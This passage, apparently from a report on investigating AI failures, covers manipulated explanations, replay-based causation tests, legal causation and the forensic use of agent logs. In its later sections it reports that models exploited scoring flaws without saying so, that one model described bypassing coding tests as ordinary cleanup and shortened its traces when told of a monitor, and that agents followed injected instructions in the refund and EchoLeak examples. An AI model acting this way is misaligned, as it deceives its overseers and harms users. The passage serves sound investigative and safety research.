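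Researchers have since developed ways to detect manipulated explanations. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces a test called AXE, which measures how well the features an explanation lists as important predict the model's outputs. An explanation that lists income as important scores badly if income barely predicts which applicants the model refuses. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), recreates the attack by Slack and colleagues. In that experiment, AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones.

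That is a good result against a known attack, but a developer who knew about AXE might look for a different attack. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a company can still make an unfair model look fair, even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

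*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues mainly that a company may not need to build a deceptive model, because it can choose among ordinary explanations. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own software, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. Ribeiro and colleagues' work on the atheism classifier was cooperative, since everyone involved wanted to find the fault, but disputes after an accident are almost always adversarial.

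Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so a company can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model that give the explanation it likes. In their experiments, four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model. In German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations, and fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. In an artificial example, changing the reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other, much as it did for the insurance claim.

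In the most troubling example, a model trained properly on breast cancer data was 96% accurate, while another trained on random labels was 36% accurate. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so a reasonable-looking explanation did not show that the model had learned anything useful.

The experiments cover tabular data and decisions about individuals, but the argument applies at least as strongly to images, where methods can disagree more. The argument is less convincing if it is taken to mean that nothing about a decision is objectively true. Although there is no single correct way to divide blame between the delay and the earlier claims in the insurance model, it is a fact that the model would have given 0.20 if the customer had reported after 3 days. Bordt and colleagues largely accept this distinction, since they recommend that outside examiners test the model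 directly.

One possible remedy is a protocol that fixes the method, settings and baseline before any dispute. The commentary on the American credit-refusal rule has long described such a method. *ExpProof* (2025) adds a technical safeguard: the company commits cryptographically to one model, then proves mathematically that it used a specified method to explain that model's decision. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model. A commitment made before an accident could also help show which version of the model the company was using.

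A protocol prevents some manipulation, but only if someone other than the company writes it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender that refuses a woman a loan. If the lender's stated rule is to change as few facts as possible, the best explanation is that a man with a slightly higher income would have got the loan. To avoid revealing this, the lender can claim afterwards that its rule was to make the smallest overall change, which leads to an explanation about her job, income and age. Both rules are reasonable. Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor often could not detect such a choice, even with full access to the procedure, because explanations already varied so much. They recommend standard procedures and reproducible results instead of trying to catch manipulation later.

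Even under a neutral protocol, the company still chooses the model, and a developer who knows the protocol can design the model around it. A court could reduce this risk by choosing the baseline after the accident, when it is too late to redesign the model involved. This works only if the company has preserved the software.

An expert appointed by the court has no reason to favour either side, but still has no single correct answer to find. In the Trivago case, the two experts' methods gave the booking sites' bids quite different importance, and a neutral expert would still have had to choose between those methods. The expert also needs more to examine than the company's explanation. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court can't judge an algorithm's reliability until somebody discloses its design, data and validation.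 Without that disclosure, a court-appointed expert can check the company's explanation little better than the customer can.

Access to the model is the best remedy. An expert who can run the insurer's model can vary the delay and the number of earlier claims without asking the insurer for an explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the company's explanations are then useless. They are right, but the expert can still use the explanation methods. A drone image has far too many pixels for anyone to test every combination, so an expert could run LIME on it to decide which parts to test first. The online messages show that this can reveal a cause nobody had thought of.

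Bordt and colleagues warn that even with full access, an examiner may need considerable staff and resources to check a system that a large team built, and may still be unable to say that a particular design choice was wrong.

### What the methods can establish about one decision

With the original model and the recorded input, an expert can use a counterfactual to test whether a particular fact changed the model's output, and the other side can repeat the calculation. If the expert reruns the refused claim with no earlier claims on record and the score falls to 0.40, the earlier claims made a difference to the output. This helps with the but-for test, although the customer must still show that the insurer's staff would have followed the lower score. The result also depends on which alternative the expert tests, since reporting after 40 days instead of 60 would not have helped her.

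An attribution explains a result only relative to a baseline. The insurer's expert can say that the delay accounts for 0.50 of the 0.80 difference between this claim and one that a customer with no earlier claims reported after 3 days, but not that the delay was "the main reason", because the 40-day baseline reverses the ranking. A careful report would state the baseline, explain why it suits the legal question, and show whether another reasonable baseline changes the ranking. If one does, the court should ignore the ranking.

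None of the methods can easily prove that a feature did not matter. With the baseline of 40 days, the delay gets a share of only 0.10, yet the insurer would have paid if the customer had reported after 3 days. A defendant who relies on a low attribution for race or age should therefore also show the result of rerunning the model with that feature changed.

A saliency map that highlights the hedge shows only that small changes to those pixels would have affected the score of the drone's detector. To find out whether the hedge caused the detector to miss the child, an expert would have to remove the hedge from the scene and rerun the detector.

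The methods also can't identify causes outside the model's inputs. Bordt and colleagues describe a medical model that attributes a patient's disease to age because its data doesn't include the smoking that caused it. Similarly, an explanation of the drone's image might correctly identify the pixels that lowered the score, but it couldn't show that somebody mislabelled the training images or that a manager approved the detector without testing it on children.

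## Replay and simulation tests of what caused a failure

A replay is an experiment on an event that has already happened, such as running the drone's software again without the hedge. An expert restores the software version the drone was using, gives it the recorded sensor data and checks that it fails as it did in the garden. She then changes one factor, keeps everything else the same and runs the software again. If the software now aborts the landing, that factor made a difference in the replay, and she can argue that it also made a difference in the garden.

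If the drone lands safely without the hedge, the expert still needs to rerun the test with the hedge in place and check that the failure recurs. Otherwise, the drone may have landed safely because of something else that the expert failed to restore. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes such a control in a test of how well AI models diagnose the mistakes of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they might refund the wrong amount. The test software repeats every recorded action up to a chosen step and verifies that each response is identical, byte for byte. It then substitutes one corrected action and lets the agent continue from there, in five separate runs. It also does five runs from the agent's original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without the correction.

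The score is the difference between the two success rates. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but there were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work even if it isn't made at the original mistake. A sudden climb might have saved the child, even though the drone's error was to fail to detect her several seconds earlier.

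### Conditions for a valid replay

A replay must use the version of the software that failed. A manufacturer that reruns the landing on this month's version can show that its current drones would avoid the child, which is useful to the aviation regulator but doesn't explain the accident. The replay also needs all the system's inputs, including anything stored from earlier, such as its map of the garden or the last few seconds of video.

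Recorded images are enough to test whether the detector recognises the child. To test whether the drone would have avoided her, the expert needs a simulator, because a drone on a different path would record different images. The simulator has to generate those images and model the wind, the rotors and the child's movements. It also has to be accurate enough that its errors would not change the result.

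A replay can depart from the original run if the saved state omits a random setting, which is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. They continued from each state with a fixed policy instead of a language model, to avoid variation from the model. When 5% of tool calls failed, the restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When 20% failed, they departed in 20. Yet five copies of the same state always matched one another. The saved states lacked only the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original.

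If an expert reruns the drone's landing five times and gets five identical crashes, she still has to compare them with the record of the accident to show that they match the real crash. Comparing only the final results would not have been enough in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, because the restored runs always received the same final grade as the original.

How closely a replay matches also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs:

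| What had to match | Settings as declared | Random generator also reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the first row came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. These mismatches hardly matter to a court asking whether an agent moved money from an account, but they could matter to an expert asking why it did, because a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it.

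### Necessary and sufficient causes

Removing a factor and rerunning the system tests whether that factor was a but-for cause, one without which the failure would not have happened. The test identifies neither of two factors if each was enough on its own to cause the failure. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, give the standard example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a forest. If either match alone would have burned the forest down, removing just one arsonist would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause.

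The same can happen to the drone. Suppose it crashed in strong wind and poor light. The table gives the results of removing the wind, the poor light, or both, under two assumptions about how the drone works.

| Strong wind | Poor light | If the crash needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Crash | Crash |
| No | Yes | Safe | Crash |
| Yes | No | Safe | Crash |
| No | No | Safe | Safe |

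If the crash needs both the wind and the light, each is necessary but not sufficient. If each is sufficient on its own, neither is necessary, and only removing both prevents the crash. In that case, an expert who removed one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from a simulated driving scene and measures how the car's behaviour changes. The method is otherwise sensible, but if two parked vans would each have made the car swerve, it could give both of them little importance, because the car would still swerve with either one removed.

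### The October 2026 study of simulated crashes

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, published in October 2026, tests combinations of objects to find which ones caused a car to crash. The investigator needs only black-box access to the car's neural controller. To reproduce a crash, for instance to test a repair, engineers look for a smallest set of obstacles that still causes it when all other objects are removed. To avoid the crash, they look for a smallest set whose removal prevents it.

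In one of the paper's examples, a car on a winding track hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles alone are not enough to reproduce it.

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a track has 19 obstacles and the one the car hit has to stay, there are more than 260,000 ways to remove some of the others. The paper's algorithm begins with 50 simulations in which it removes obstacles at random. From the removals that changed the outcome, it keeps the smallest sets and gives each obstacle a "degree of responsibility":

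responsibility = 1 / (number of obstacles in the smallest such set that contains it)

An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if another obstacle has to be removed with it. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes. Finally, it tests subsets of the removed obstacles to find which ones it could have left in place. A poor ranking slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong.

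The researchers generated 1,500 crashes on 15 tracks in two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. Their algorithm needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied greatly. With 16 obstacles on one of the wide LiteRacer tracks, it needed 56 simulations instead of 232. With 19 obstacles on MetaDrive's curved track, it needed 324 instead of 340.

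They also used the necessary obstacles to look for a similar scene in which the crash does not happen. In LiteRacer, both their method and random changes always found one, though their method usually altered the scene less. MetaDrive was harder. On its straight track with 19 obstacles and a limit of 100 simulations, their method succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 30% for random changes and 25% for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past simulations. Each figure comes from only 20 crashes, but their method had the highest success rate on every MetaDrive track.

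The study is good evidence that investigators can find necessary causes without access to a network's internals, provided they have an accurate simulator. Every crash was simulated, so the study doesn't show that investigators would have such a simulator after a real accident. The car always began from the same state, the obstacles stood still, and nothing else varied between runs. The method also holds the shape of the track fixed, so it can't identify a badly designed bend as a cause.

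Investigators also need to define "the same crash" carefully. A set of obstacles counts as necessary if the car no longer hits the original obstacle, even if it then hits another one. Elimelech and colleagues had defended this choice in an earlier study of 32 simulated crashes, arguing that the investigator wants to explain a particular crash. A regulator deciding whether a repair is safe would still have to check how the altered run ends.

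Removing an object is also a crude change. It can show whether the drone would have landed safely in an empty garden, but the parents may want to know whether it would have missed the child if she had been a metre further away. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) move obstacles as well as remove them, and consider how large a change is needed to avoid the failure.

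### When the system varies between runs

A language model on a provider's servers can respond differently to the same input even at its least random setting, partly because the way the servers group requests affects the arithmetic. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns an agent many times and reports how often it fails, with a margin of error. One rerun is weak evidence, and even five can miss a failure. An agent that fails 14% of the time has a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of succeeding in all five.

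Shah describes a customer-support agent that issues a full refund after a message tells it to ignore its rules and do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator runs the agent 100 times on the recorded message and it wrongly issues the refund in 14 runs. She then deletes the instruction from the message and runs the agent another 100 times, and it wrongly issues the refund in 2.

The instruction makes the failure seven times as likely, which is all the company needs to know to decide whether to filter such messages. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call the company's question one about the effects of causes. A court asks about the cause of an effect, in this case whether the agent that paid this customer would have done so without the instruction.

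The two rates set limits on the answer, by the same calculation as for the drone's failure rates in poor light. At most 2 of the 14 failures would have happened anyway, so if the real incident resembled the reruns, the probability that the instruction caused it is at least

1 − 2/14 = 12/14 ≈ 86%.

The probability that the instruction caused the failure could be as high as 100%, if the runs that fail without the instruction are all ones that would have succeeded with it. In general, the minimum is 1 − 1/*RR*, where *RR* is the failure rate with the instruction divided by the failure rate without it. A ratio above 2 therefore puts the probability above one half, which might satisfy a civil court, but a ratio below 2 doesn't prove that the probability is one half or less, because it lowers only the minimum.

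The 86% minimum is also correct only if the measured rates are exact. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.63 to 30, and at 1.63 the minimum drops to 39%. If 1,000 runs of each kind gave the same rates, the low end of the interval would be about 4.4 and the minimum there would be 77%. Extra runs often cost little compared with a lawsuit. Civil courts don't generally demand 95% confidence, but an expert who gives the 86% without the range makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

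The rates can't show whether this refund would have happened anyway, no matter how many runs there are. They also don't rule out other causes. If a lower refund limit would have stopped the agent from paying, the high limit was also a but-for cause. Dawid and colleagues note that the probabilities of several causes can add up to more than 100%.

An investigator could make a replay closer to the original failure by reusing the random numbers from that run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to regenerate a model's text after a change while keeping the original random numbers. If nobody saved them, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer numbers that could have produced the recorded text. Both methods rely on an assumed formula for how random numbers select each word, and another formula that fits the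 same text could give a different answer.

Finding the step that caused an agent's failure is hard because rerunning from an early step also re-randomises every later one, so a harmless early step can appear influential. To address this, Shah looks for the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the failure rate. If two mistakes are both needed for the failure, testing them separately assigns the full effect to each, so Shah divides the effect between them using Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. So far, the evidence that this approach works comes from small artificial models with known causes.

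### A reconstructed run is not the original

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. She stood up and walked to the pavement. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

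That comparison begins when the child appears. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that a careful driver would already have slowed down in the chaos of school drop-off, or would have taken another route. His objection would hold even if Waymo's figure were exactly right, because his comparison starts earlier, before the child appears.

An expert who replays a failure in simulation should run the test from several starting points and report all the results. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only one reaction time before the failure, because an earlier restart could send the car somewhere else entirely. But a late restart tests only the emergency response. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a pedestrian hidden from a self-driving car by a turning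 truck until it is too late to stop. A replay that begins when the car detects the pedestrian would reveal no mistake, even if the car had made one earlier.

A simulation also has to account for how other people react. In the simulations in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle keeps to its predetermined path whatever the self-driving car does. A real driver might have braked or swerved. Waymo acknowledged a related problem in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), where it called its "what if" simulations "informative, but not definitive" and said that models of human behaviour were still being refined.

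The best answer to the general objection is to check the replay against the record. Before changing anything, the drone expert should simulate the actual landing and report how far the simulated height, path and rotor speeds differ from the logged ones. If she doesn't know the wind exactly, she should repeat the test across the range of plausible winds and say whether the result holds throughout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study of agents to publish a measured rate of agreement with the original run. They found no such rate published for any of the methods they reviewed. For models that can't repeat a run exactly, they suggest comparing failure rates and setting the acceptable difference in advance.

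The expert can't validate the altered run against a recording, because nobody recorded the same landing without the hedge. She can check the simulator against other real landings in open gardens. If it predicts them well, she has more reason to trust the altered run, but she still can't prove that it is right.

### How the law treats the same question

Courts in English-speaking countries usually apply the but-for test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. They make an exception when the test would clear every wrongdoer. For example, if two arsonists set separate fires and either fire alone would have burned down the forest, both arsonists are liable.

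Courts are less strict about omissions, which matter in many complaints about AI systems. Suppose a delivery drone's manufacturer failed to send out a safety warning, and the company operating the drone never read such warnings. Either omission was enough to keep the drone flying, so neither is a but-for cause, and courts have mostly found nobody liable in such cases. A replay can show that either omission alone would have had the same effect, but whether anyone is liable depends on the legal rule.

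In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court called the but-for test "sometimes inadequate". It held that every case of COVID-19 in the country by the date of a government restriction was a cause of that restriction, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. The dispute was about insurance policies, so the reasoning may not apply to injuries, but learned systems raise the same difficulty. If thousands of mislabelled images taught the detector to ignore small figures, deleting any one of them and retraining would probably change nothing.

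The expert must also remove the right factor. Rerunning the afternoon without the drone would show only that the drone hit the child, which nobody disputes. To test whether careless labelling caused the injury, she would have to retrain the detector on correctly labelled images. Because training also involves chance, she would need to retrain it several times and compare failure rates.

Someone can cause a failure without being to blame for it. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) simulates a collision between an overtaking car and an oncoming car that accelerates. Both actions were necessary for the crash, but each driver's share of the blame depends on the order of events and on local law. Courts also ask whether the harm is too remote from the mistake. If somebody had deliberately jammed the drone's sensors, a common-law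 court might decide that this broke the chain of causation between the manufacturer's error and the injury, even if a replay showed that the drone would have landed safely without the error.

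## Studies of the logs, reasoning traces and internal states of AI agents

An expert can replay a customer-support agent's wrongful refund only if someone kept the customer's message, the agent's settings and the model version. AI agents can leave more readable evidence than a drone or a car because they work largely in text. The refund agent may leave its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's messages, the documents it looked up, the commands it sent to other software and the notes it saved for later. It may also leave a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. Investigators have to find out which of these records survive, who holds them, and whether the reasoning trace is an accurate account of what produced the refund.

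### What survives, and who can use it

Investigators of computer crime collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an "order of volatility" for AI systems, which runs from the shortest-lived evidence to the most durable:

| | Evidence | Whether an investigator can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, with the model's internal calculations | Rarely, and usually only if someone set up a recording beforehand |
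| 2 | The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | Only if someone logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Messages to and from tools, while in transit | Only if someone was already capturing the traffic |
| 4 | Working memory of the computer that runs the agent | In principle, but the tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually, if logging was on |
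| 6 | The document collection the agent searches | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved records of tool use, and the agent's own memory | Often, if the agent's software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of training | Yes for the developer, seldom for anyone else |

The company that runs the refund agent should therefore save its prompts and logs and copy its document collection before it negotiates with the provider about the model, because the documents may change within a day, while the model's weights will probably still exist in a month.

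In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document in the firm's collection or hidden instructions in a message. The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may have been weak. The assistant may also have given harmful advice while working as designed, without any attack.

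The firm exports its logs, prompts and records of tool use, and freezes its document collection. Rerunning the parts it controls can rule out the corrupted document as the only cause, but cannot show whether the model is at fault. The checks on transactions ran as configured, but they may have been badly designed.

The provider has the weights and fine-tuning data, so it can link the steering to poisoned examples. The regulator has only transcripts and a version label for a model that the provider has since updated, so it cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or the inputs.

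A client who lost money may need only the firm's records, which show a transaction that nobody authorised. But to recover its loss from the provider, the firm needs the provider's own finding. In the example, the provider supplies this evidence against itself, which a real provider's lawyers might be less willing to allow.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what a real agent, the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw, leaves on a computer. OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files, web browser, email and messaging apps, and can run around the clock. The researchers installed it on a virtual Linux computer, gave it a series of tasks and copied the whole disk after each one. Comparing consecutive copies showed which files each task had created, changed, renamed or deleted.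 They also read the program's source code to learn where it stores data.

They sort the evidence into five "planes", each of which answers a different question:

| Plane | Question | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent arrive at its decision? | Reasoning traces, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What was it able and allowed to do? | Settings, permissions, standing instructions |
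| Knowledge and recall | What information had it accumulated? | Daily notes, saved facts about the user |
| Communication | Who told it what, and what could they see? | Messages, attachments |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and their results, scheduled tasks |

The most useful file was the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, the reasoning trace, and each tool call with its time, inputs and result. An investigator can often follow a request through the trace to the command the agent ran. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the evidence stays on the disk.

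Separate log files also record when each tool call started and ended. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. But whenever OpenClaw starts, it deletes logs older than 24 hours. An investigator who starts the assistant to examine it could destroy the records needed for this check, much as Tesla might have done by starting the Autopilot computer in the Benavides case.

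Readers of the transcripts can also mistake who gave an order. OpenClaw's main agent can start helper agents, and a helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from a user. Someone who read only that file might blame a person for a decision the agent made. A transcript also does not prove what the user saw, because it can include reasoning and tool results that the program never displayed.

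OpenClaw does not store the full text that the model received at each step. An investigator can partly rebuild it from the transcript, which records changes the agent made to its own files but not changes the user made to them in another program. The reasoning trace may also be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning, sometimes with an encrypted version, instead of the full text. They thought the summaries from one Gemini model were insightful and comprehensive. A summary can still omit the sentence that matters most in a dispute, and only the provider could check whether it did.

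The agent did not always behave the same way, even with every setting fixed. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons: the model's output is partly random, the notes and files it receives change slightly between runs, and outside services return different replies. The settings, stored passwords and folder layout were the same in every run.

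An investigator can therefore rely on finding OpenClaw's settings in the expected place, but the lack of a scheduled task does not prove that nobody asked for a reminder. A rerun that takes different steps does not prove the transcript false either. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation of what the agent did. The recorded tool calls can still show which steps it took in the original run.

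The study covers one version of one program on one operating system, and it left out working memory and network traffic. Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents. The researchers in that earlier study recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of tool use, partly because they had not looked for traces and partly because AutoGen had dropped its logging feature.

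### From records to causes

A transcript shows what an agent did but does not sort the possible causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow a method from aviation, where investigators work back from a pilot's error to the conditions and company decisions behind it. They look for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** are the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
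- **Contextual factors** are the task, the tools and the information the agent had at the time. A support agent might give generic advice because the order database temporarily refused its requests.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people.

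They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. The system factor was that Microsoft's software blocked neither the instructions nor the leak. The contextual factor was the malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

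Public information cannot settle that last point. A customer whose data leaked may not care, since the other two factors are enough to show a security failure. Microsoft has more reason to care, because training a model to recognise hidden instructions is a different fix from training it to refuse them.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should identify the exact versions of the model and system, the tools involved, and settings such as the random seed. It can include logs with personal details removed. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a record of what changed in each new version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, such as the contents of a shopping agent's basket.

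They suggest that companies keep records for a standard period and extend it after an incident, rather than keep everything indefinitely. They also suggest longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some customers opt out of storage entirely, which may make a full investigation impossible after an incident involving one of those customers.

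Companies may need to keep logs for longer to investigate security incidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, collected advice from 23 experts on what to report when someone attacks an agent. They point out that an attacker can compromise an agent in small steps, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could pass before anyone notices. They want companies to record every change to an agent's memory, where each retrieved document came from, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call. They also want the records to distinguish the tools an agent used from those it could have used.

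More data does not always make a log easier to interpret. If an agent operates a website, the log may show only where on the screen it clicked, but an investigator needs to know that the button there was labelled "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, and that detailed reports could expose personal data or trade secrets. They therefore recommend tamper-resistant storage and distinguish the evidence a company preserves from the part it discloses.

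Insurers could give companies a financial reason to keep such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The cause of a failure matters to insurers beyond the individual claim because three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could lead to claims from many policyholders at once.

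### Checking an agent's account against its actions

A log of an agent's actions often doesn't show why the agent took them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that investigates why customers cannot connect to a database. The agent checks the "listeners", the programs that accept incoming connections, and finds that one has stopped. The tool calls would be identical whether it checked them as part of a systematic search or because the error message contained a clue.

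Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, want agents to fill in a structured record as they go. At each step, the agent writes down why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. In the example, the agent notes that the connections failed because the listener had stopped, but that it doesn't yet know why the listener stopped. It therefore changes its plan, examines the listener's machine and finds that the machine had run out of memory.

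The agent writes this record itself, so the reasons it gives could be made up. To check the rest of the record, three separate programs log the agent's requests to its tools, its commands to the operating system and its changes to files. The agent can read these logs but cannot edit them. After the session, another program compares the logs with the agent's record. This reveals actions the agent left out or made up, and errors such as reporting a search in Montreal when it sent a request for Ashburn. The program then gives the record a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1.

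The score measures whether the agent reported its actions correctly, which is narrower than faithfulness. An agent could list every action accurately, give a false reason for each and still score 1. The logs can expose some false reasons, such as a claim to have ruled out a network fault when the agent never ran a network test. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published full test results, so the scheme's error rate is unknown. Its advantage in court is that a judge can understand a comparison between two lists without knowing how neural networks work.

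### How often a trace reveals a known influence

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers need a case in which they already know what influenced the answer. They usually create one by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, for instance that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions it. The measure of faithfulness is

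the number of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint / the number of switched answers.

Some models switch answers by chance, so careful studies also measure how often that happens and correct for it.

Anthropic's researchers published the best-known results in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in nearly every case, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

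Both models are now old, and later studies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found that traces acknowledged hints more often. In *Lie to Me* (2026), about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and in 55.4% of them the trace acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. A claimant who receives only the agent's final explanation may therefore lack the most important evidence.

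The studies used different models and different ways of counting, so these percentages do not show that models became three times as honest in a year. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search, which could count a trace that mentions the hint only to dismiss it. Researchers can read the full trace of an open-weight model, but investigators of a commercial agent may get only the provider's summary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September, describes less encouraging results for a leading commercial model. In similar tests, a second model read the trace and judged whether a planted change had affected the answer. Astra's traces revealed less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared.

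Some of it remained in one set of health questions, where the planted information shifted Astra's answers but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of that information. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's did. This is the reverse of the pattern in the open-weight models, so an investigator should obtain both the trace and the answer and not assume that the trace is more likely to disclose what influenced the answer.

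The wording of a trace can also obscure what happened. In a test with coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while its predecessor more openly described bypassing the rules. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. A lawyer reading such a trace could easily miss the workaround and would need a programmer to compare the description with the code.

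Astra writes shorter reasoning traces partly because it can do far more than earlier models without visible reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. An empty trace is therefore not evidence that the task required no reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what its traces contained and sometimes shortened them when told about a monitor. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

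Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models to write more informative traces also made the traces more faithful, although it is unclear how well the gains survive further training. The paper lists three ways reading a trace can fail: the information is missing, nobody can understand it, or the reader draws the wrong conclusion. A court can solve the last problem by appointing a better reader, but it cannot solve the first, because the model never wrote the information down.

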